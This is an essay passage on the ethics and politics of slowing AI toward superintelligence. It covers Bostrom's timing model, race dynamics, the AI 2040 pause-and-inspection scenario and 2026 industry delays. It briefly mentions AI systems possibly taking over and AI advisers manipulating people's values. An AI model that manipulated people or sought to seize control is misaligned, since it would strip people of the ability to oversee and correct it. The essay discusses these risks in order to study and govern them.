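People with less time left should want a shorter delay. Suppose one person can expect to live 10 more years and another 60, each with a constant yearly chance of dying. Under Bostrom's rule, the first should accept a launch once the risk has fallen to 48 percent, and the second once it has fallen to 13 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the first should wait about four months and the second almost 13 years.

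Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people have less to lose, so a government that prioritizes the worst off should hurry more. A grandmother might still prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want to hurry for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people making decisions for them thought they would give up more. This counts against the reply that somebody of 85 has already had a full life. Gradualists trust experience over forecasts, so they can hardly dismiss what these patients say about being old.

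### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm, and two bear directly on values. If AI development stops while chips and algorithms keep improving, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends, before people have had a chance to adapt to weaker systems. In the imagined town, a ten-year ban might end with a choice between no AI system and one that can run every office at once, without the intermediate stages that gradual transformation needs.

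A temporary halt could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may decide to wait a little longer. The people who set the date will tend to be neither very old nor very ill, so they will have less to lose by waiting, and so will their successors. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless one dominant country or international body controlled the timing.

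This danger is greater when the aim of slowing down is to let people's values keep pace. Bostrom's rule at least gives a level of risk at which to stop waiting, even if nobody can measure the risk accurately. Residents who are still working out what they care about have no such threshold, and they can always ask for more time. An expiry date, like the one on New York's school pause, forces officials to reconsider the pause, but they can extend it.

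### What the calculation leaves out

The model's short delays result partly from a simplifying assumption that 2.5 percent of people die each year. About 170,000 people die each day in a world of about 8.2 billion, which is less than 0.8 percent a year. The rate is this low because most people alive now are young enough to have decades left. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the best time to launch under the same rule is when the risk falls to about 6 percent, and the best delay for a starting risk of 20 percent rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Even so, the model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

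The highest acceptable risk also depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised the average person's remaining years from 40 to only 60, rather than to 1,400, that limit would fall from 97 to 33 percent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point.

Another objection concerns a footnote where Bostrom writes that the probability in his model could also stand for the share of people who die. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that a plan certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each would then score the same as a 97 percent risk of killing everybody. Most people would call such a plan monstrous. The critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the risk to everybody is worse, because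 the surviving 3 percent could at least have descendants. Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that people may have other reasons to object to killing some so that others benefit. That is a fair answer, but it also means that life expectancy cannot settle when to launch.

The most important omission for gradual transformation is what people want besides a long and pleasant life. Jan Kulveit, who helped develop the argument about gradual disempowerment, objected that people also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and "to live in a world which they understand". Bostrom replied that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better and perhaps by enhancing their minds, and that most people already treat their devices, and to some extent their institutions, as black boxes. He is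 right about the devices. But enhancing people's minds is one of the changes that gradualists most want to take slowly, so it can't be a reason not to slow down.

Bostrom's model has only two outcomes, death and a much longer life. A gradualist also fears a third, in which everybody survives in a society they would have refused. The model can represent this by giving life after the launch a lower quality score, but the extra length outweighs the loss of quality. If life became a tenth as good, launching would still increase expected quality-adjusted life as long as the risk of death was below 71 percent. Somebody would also have to choose the score, and people may judge the same life very differently before and after the change.

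The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. He argues that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. He expects most people to refuse even a 1 percent chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He also suspects that readers will take Bostrom's paper as a case for speed, while Bostrom can defend it if challenged by pointing to its narrow assumptions. Bostrom does write that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

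Häggström's demand for consent is close to the central rule of gradual transformation, and its absence from Bostrom's argument is a serious gap. But a majority vote would not resolve the objection of a patient who is dying now, because most voters would be healthy people with decades to live, deciding how long she has to wait.

### Future people

Far more people may live in the future than are alive today, which at first seems to make delay even worse. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by not yet having settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains 10¹³ stars and that each could power computers capable of 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the computers could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lived for about a century, humanity would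 lose about 10²⁹ lives with every second of delay. For readers who doubt that a computer could run a person, he also gave a lower estimate, based on ten billion biological humans around each star, of more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety should come before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. If people could use the galaxies' resources for a billion years, 1 percent of that time would be 10 million years. He therefore held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. By existential risk he meant the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

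Delay slightly reduces how much of the universe people can ever reach, because the universe's expansion carries distant galaxies away. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the part that people could still influence the "affectable universe". It shrinks by only about one part in five billion a year (Ord, 2020, *The Precipice*), so a century of delay would lose one part in 50 million. If that century raised the chance of a good future by a thousandth of a percentage point, the gain would be 500 times the loss.

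On this view, slowing down could be worthwhile for the sake of values as well as safety. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* counts improving humanity's guiding values as one way to make the whole future better, alongside reducing existential risk and advancing progress. A civilization that rushed into slightly worse values and kept them would lose a fraction of the value of its entire future. So even a small chance of avoiding this mistake could justify a long period of gradual change.

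But waiting is also dangerous. Suppose each year before superintelligence carries a 0.1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from another cause, such as an engineered plague. Over a century, the risk adds up to about 9.5 percent, far more than the loss from receding galaxies. A century's delay would then be worthwhile only if gradual change raised the chance of a good future enough to outweigh that risk.

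Whether slowing down is harmful also depends on how humanity ends. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers what would happen if all progress came a year sooner. If an outside event such as the death of the sun ends humanity on a fixed date, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, probably much higher quality. But if progress causes the end, for instance through a new weapon, the end also comes a year sooner, and people lose a year like the present one. By the same reasoning, slowing everything down by a year is harmful in the first case and beneficial in the second.

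The case for patience depends on the ethical assumptions that well-being can be added up across lives, that people who may never exist count, that their lives would be worth living, and that distant lives matter about as much as present ones. Bostrom thought the argument could survive some discounting of the future, but over such long periods the rate would have to be very low. At 1 percent a year, a life 10,000 years away counts for less than 10⁻⁴² of a life today, enough to cancel out even his enormous numbers of future lives.

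Someone who counts only existing people will put more weight on speed, as Bostrom noted in 2003. His two papers reach different conclusions mainly because he counts different people in each. In the discussion of the later paper, he said that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might deserve a place in a mixed view.

Even modest concern for future people greatly lengthens the delay in Bostrom's model. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay cuts the risk at launch from about 19 to about 6 percent and lowers people's remaining life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years.

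### Letting medicine go faster

The interests of present and future people would conflict less if medicine could advance quickly while minds, relationships and government changed slowly. Christiano's plan already includes this selective pacing.

Better medicine would also mean that fewer people die while waiting for the rest of the transformation. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then mean five years at today's risk of death and 45 at about a tenth of it. The total risk would be lower than that of waiting ten years now, and most people could expect to survive. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, after far more safety research. People could decide to wait before the treatments existed, as long as they were confident the treatments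 were coming.

How well this works depends on how much medicine can achieve without superintelligence. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that people could get very ambitious benefits from AI without building autonomous systems that can do everything. Bostrom was less confident. He hoped AI might speed up ageing research before full superintelligence arrived, but pointed out that progress so far had been slow. New treatments also need long clinical trials, and then years to reach most of the world. A government could shorten the trials only by changing how it approves medicines, and the approval process is one of the areas that selective pacing is meant to slow down. Forethought argues more generally that an area that advances alone may have to wait for the rest.

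Some medicine also changes what the slower track is supposed to protect. A vaccine hardly does, but regrowing the lost neurons of somebody with Alzheimer's disease alters her mind, even if her family would call it a cure. A treatment for ageing would alter marriage, careers and inheritance, and could keep the same people in power for centuries. It would also slow generational replacement, and with it the spread of new values. So although longer lives would make waiting safer, people might also have to wait longer.

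Selective pacing can still work in part if a council sorts treatments by what they change rather than by whether a doctor provides them. The council could let a treatment proceed quickly if it restores an ability patients already value, patients can stop taking it, and it does not force their neighbours to live differently. A cancer drug would usually pass. A treatment for ageing would fail the last test once most people took it, but so many lives would depend on it that the council should probably allow it anyway and deal with the consequences separately, for example by limiting mayors to eight years in office however long they live.

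Someone also has to decide which track a treatment belongs on, and whoever does so controls what goes to a vote. A company that wanted to avoid a vote on altering people's minds could describe its brain implant as a treatment for mild depression. The council should give the decision to people who have no stake in the product, and let residents challenge their decisions.

Selective pacing is no better than any other delay for a patient whose illness only a superintelligence could cure. The council would have to tell her that she will probably die while her neighbours work out what they value.

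## Whether competition allows a deliberate pace

Suppose the town across the river from Joan's automates every office within two years, uses the savings to cut taxes and draws businesses away. Joan's council can rush to copy it, which leaves residents no time to judge each stage, or keep to its schedule and grow poorer and less influential. Anyone who slows down alone faces the same choice, so critics doubt that gradual transformation is possible when rivals won't slow down too.

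Even if some towns in a region keep to a slow pace, the region's values can shift without anybody changing their mind. Suppose ten towns start with equal economies. Five automate quickly and grow by 10 percent a year, while five automate slowly and grow by 2 percent. After 30 years, the slow towns' share of the region's economy has fallen from half to about 9 percent. Their residents may have thought much harder about how they want to live, but the fast towns now pay for most of the region's newspapers, schools and election campaigns.

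### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how cautious rival teams can be when *n* of them race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, set by chance, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

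A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind losing to a safe rival, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself, every team chooses

*s* = μ/(*ne*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both lead to fewer precautions. If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). If everybody knows everything, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*. Any more caution would make it worthwhile for the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake.

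The table uses these formulas with μ = 1, so the best possible team taking every precaution would tie with the worst possible team taking none.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

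*Chance of disaster*

Extra rivals raise the risk in every row. (They can lower it when enmity is very slight, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two.) Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that knows it is behind can catch up only by cutting precautions, and one that knows it is barely ahead has little room for caution. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart. In the model, a lead that small allows very little safety.

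The model assumes a single race with one winner, between teams that cannot make agreements and do not answer to a government. It also considers only safety, and competitive pressure on values may be worse. A company has some reason to be careful about safety because it could be among the victims of a disaster it causes. But it may lose nothing by hurrying people through a change they would have rejected, especially if they adapt to it and keep paying.

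### When rivals leave a choice

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that over long periods, military and economic competition pushes whole societies down similar paths, because those that pass up a powerful technology lose wealth or wars to those that adopt it. Most scholars of technology stress that people shape it, and Dafoe agreed that they do, particularly in the details and over short periods. Stockholm could vote on its congestion charge because a bad choice would not have exposed it to conquest by another city. The Amish can refuse whole categories of machinery partly because the United States defends them.

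Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is the usual example of a country that restricted a powerful weapon and survived. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers, and in 1575 gunners helped the warlord Oda Nobunaga win the battle of Nagashino. After the Tokugawa family took control in the early 1600s, it licensed gunsmiths and limited what they could make. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized this as a voluntary return to the sword. Later historians thought Perrin had exaggerated. Japan mostly stopped fighting with guns and improving them, but the regional lords kept guns in store and many farmers used them to drive off wild animals.

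Japan's restraint lasted for more than two centuries. The shoguns had already beaten their rivals at home, and no foreign power was both close enough and interested enough to attack. Then in 1853 American warships arrived with far better guns and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate gave way the following year, began buying modern weapons, and fell in 1868. So restraint was possible while foreign rivals stayed away, but it left Japan almost no time to prepare when they came.

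Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gathered many other cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022). He argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back, because a technology nobody built is easy to overlook. That seems right, but we can learn little about AI from a case unless the technology offered a real advantage to whoever went ahead, and in many of the best-known cases it did not. American and Soviet engineers gave up on digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, which spread fallout and saved little money. Geneticists halted some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, but only until they agreed on safety rules.

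The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The Soviet Union, which did see an advantage in them, signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. For years, other countries could not prove that it was cheating.

Nuclear weapons are better evidence for restraint, because they plainly offer an advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Many countries that could have built a bomb decided against it, with the help of inspections, export controls and the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. However, the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads, and the limits they later agreed to left each with enough to destroy the other.

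This record suggests that competitive pressure will differ greatly between uses of AI. A school district that bans chatbots for a year loses little to its neighbours, while an AI company that stops improving its models for that long could lose most of its customers, and its government may fear losing a war. Joan's council would have the most freedom over schools and the least over anything that determines where businesses locate.

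### Pausing competition by agreement

Rivals could also slow down together. The most detailed proposal for this is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. It is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI research and open it to each other's inspectors, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

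Since neither government trusts the other, the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They track down existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. The scenario estimates that they would find 98.5 percent of these chips. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other's machines are doing.

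After that, both countries raise a common ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

#### Enforcement and reversal

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement between the United States and China meant to make progress reversible, so that a government that breaks the deal gains nothing from the computers built under it. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them an encrypted message to continue.

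To a gradualist, reversing the change means restoring the old way of life. Destroying the data centres would restore the old balance of power between two governments, but not that way of life. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, and the rest live on a dividend from what the machines produce. If the machines disappeared, these people would lose their income, and many would no longer know how to do their old jobs.

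#### A slowdown that still outpaces people

Plan A is slow only compared with the alternative. Under the deal, countries cap economic growth at one doubling a year. An economy growing at an ordinary 3 percent takes about 23 years to double, so each year of the slowdown could bring as much growth as those 23 years. East Germans' views on what the state owes people who are ill were still adjusting after 27 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, expects social change to lag well behind the economy because people will still think at their usual speed. He hopes AI advisers will help them keep up, which would also give the advisers a lot of influence over what people conclude.

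Astral Codex Ten explains why the plan does not go slower. The deal might not last. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran held for barely two years. A secret project using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors never found could reach dangerous capabilities after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous system that once needed a city-sized data centre might eventually run on a university's computers, which nobody could monitor. These problems leave a few decades at most, less than the generations Christiano wanted.

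Some readers discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement online favoured a pause of 25 years or more. One wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that wiser people could decide about superintelligence. An author of Plan A replied that the public would need at least two generations to accept such enhancement. If that is right, Plan A ends well before people could decide about such a change.

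#### Objections to the deal

Forethought's main worry is that the world's computing power would keep growing during the pause. It would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the plan estimates that every tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the burst would be about 25 times as fast. In 2040, after four, it would be about 600 times as fast, and a process that might once have taken a year could be over in a day. This is a serious problem for gradualists, because a failed pause could leave people with fewer intermediate stages than no pause.

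The threat of destruction might not prevent cheating. Inspectors would need to notice it almost at once, since even a few days could be too long, and the other government would then have to wreck most of both countries' industry. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because by 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, but after the destruction the surviving reserves would leave it with about a tenth as much. Forethought would rather limit hardware and let software improve slowly, partly because governments could build more data centres later but would be very reluctant to tear down the ones they had.

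The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan provides no way to settle disagreements short of this destruction. When a Chinese company in the scenario makes a risky discovery, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. One of the plan's authors replied that this would still be better than the current situation, and invited proposals for a better procedure. The essay also points out that inspectors could read most of what people ask their AI systems. That could harm public judgment directly, since people may not explore unpopular opinions if two governments could be reading.

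Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that much of the inspection technology does not exist yet, though the scenario has it working worldwide in about three years. That much time may not be available. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that without a deliberate slowdown, AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers sometime in 2027. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland and Kokotajlo both work, puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

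### Letting AI systems do the competing

Christiano thought that stopping competition was too much to ask, because it would mean halting any economic development that might give one side an advantage later. His alternative is decoupling, which lets competition continue without determining what people come to value. Suppose two rivals, Alice and Bob, each have an AI system that earns money and provides protection as its owner intends. They can take as long as they like to work out what they want, then tell the systems how to use what they have gained. Neither loses ground by thinking slowly, provided their systems compete as well as anybody else's.

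Joan's town might let an AI-run port compete with the town across the river while residents take twenty years over the schools. The port's profits would pay for the delay. This works only if the port never requires residents to change how they live, for example by sending their children to be trained for the port.

#### Persuasion

Christiano did not think the separation could be complete. People need to talk to one another to decide what they want, and anyone they talk to may try to manipulate them. If Alice suspects that Bob is becoming a better manipulator, she has a reason to make herself smarter quickly, even though she wanted to do so slowly. They could deliberate apart, but then they could not learn from each other and might be hostile when they met again, and Christiano had no clean answer to this problem.

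Much of this worry came from the computer scientist Wei Dai. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), he argued that an AI system that tries to help people might still accidentally corrupt their values by giving them powers and choices their experience has not prepared them for. He also expected deliberate manipulation to be easier than defence against it. An attacker can measure success by whether the target votes or pays as intended, but a defender has to recognise when someone has changed her mind for a good reason, and there is no agreed test for that.

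Dai's argument is a particular problem for decoupling because it applies even when every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Bob's system can follow his wishes completely and still try to manipulate Alice. The tests that distinguish learning from adjustment would help Alice a little, but an attacker could study them too.

#### Lost discipline and unequal power

Christiano also worried about losing the good that competition does. At present, a community that reasons badly tends to lose money and influence to communities that reason better. If AI systems looked after everybody's interests equally well, a community could drift into absurd beliefs and still control a large share of the world's resources. He still favoured decoupling on balance, and suggested keeping some harmless competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live. Joan's town, for example, could learn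 a lot from residents moving across the river, as long as losing a few did not ruin it.

Timing is another difficulty. Before anyone knows who will win, Alice and Bob would both agree to treat the loser with respect. But if they talk slowly while their systems compete at full speed, Alice or Bob may become far more powerful before they reach an agreement, and then have less reason to compromise. So they may have to settle the most important terms quickly, before they have had time to think about them.

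Competition could also favour people who care less about keeping their values. Suppose Alice checks every new AI system to make sure it is still aligned with her values, while Bob accepts whatever works. If they start with equal wealth and the checks reduce the growth of hers from 11 to 10 percent a year, Bob will have about two and a half times as much as she does after a century. Defenders of decoupling reply that checking may take few resources once AI systems can do it well, though careful people could still lose ground before then.

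Decoupling depends most on AI systems that people can safely trust with their money and defence. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. He is the main advocate of decoupling and may still favour it in the long run, but for now even he thinks that people have to slow the competition itself.

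### What companies and governments have done so far

Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf welcomed the criticism of commercial racing but questioned whether the industry should set its own pace, especially when the proposal came from the company that was winning.

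The White House took up a milder version. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits may make AI safer, but they do not by themselves slow its development.

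On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's weights (the files someone would need to steal to run it) and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

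These waits are short because AI companies are racing each other. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount in the autumn, and gave rough odds to explain why Anthropic won't stop alone. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast, and 60 percent when somebody else does, then stopping makes everyone less safe. The argument is valid, but any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can use it. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell a real pause from an ordinary gap between training runs.

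#### How much time this buys

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the next model is only one source of progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

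| Measure | What the time is for | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Security and alignment | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Limiting how fast AI improves itself | 37 days for superintelligence, if kept up (Gould and Bostock) |
| Proposed wait of 60–90 days | The same | 126 days for superintelligence, with a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
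| White House accord | Controls and audits, with no limit on speed | None intended |
| *AI 2040* | Mainly alignment, also spreading power and preparing society | About ten years |

These estimates all come from one group's model and could be badly wrong. But even twice the 126 days would fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted for alignment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had criticised Amodei for offering, in these terms, to slow to about 50 in his first essay. After the second essay, he decided that 85 was more accurate.

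OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on common limits to training, based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The limits would allow more time for safety work and would stay in place until developers could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limits would help but expect companies to find ways round them.

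Amodei is more hopeful about competition. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice, job candidates and customers start asking for it elsewhere, and rivals copy it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens, but points out that a company leading the field also pulls its rivals towards superintelligence. The mechanism would give the public more time to think only if customers or staff demanded it, and customers mostly want the better model sooner.

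#### Time for the public

None of the companies' measures gives the public much time to judge anything. Amodei's first essay mentions public deliberation as a further benefit of going slowly, but the delay he announced in November was for work inside Anthropic. Among the proposals, *AI 2040* comes closest to including public judgment, since Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that a delay would give society "more time to prepare". But preparing for superintelligence assumes it is coming, and the plan does not include asking people at each stage whether they want the next one.

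A waiting period could serve the public if companies used it differently. AI companies are automating their own research early, which speeds up everything that follows. Kokotajlo would prefer them to automate AI research last. People would then encounter each new generation of systems at work and school before those systems helped build the next one. *AI 2040* recommends limiting the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells, which would have a similar effect.

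Anthropic has also paused some model launches, which reduces misuse but keeps people from gaining experience with the newest systems. Even if the public could use each model throughout a 90-day wait, they would have less than half the time Stockholm's residents had to try out a toll.
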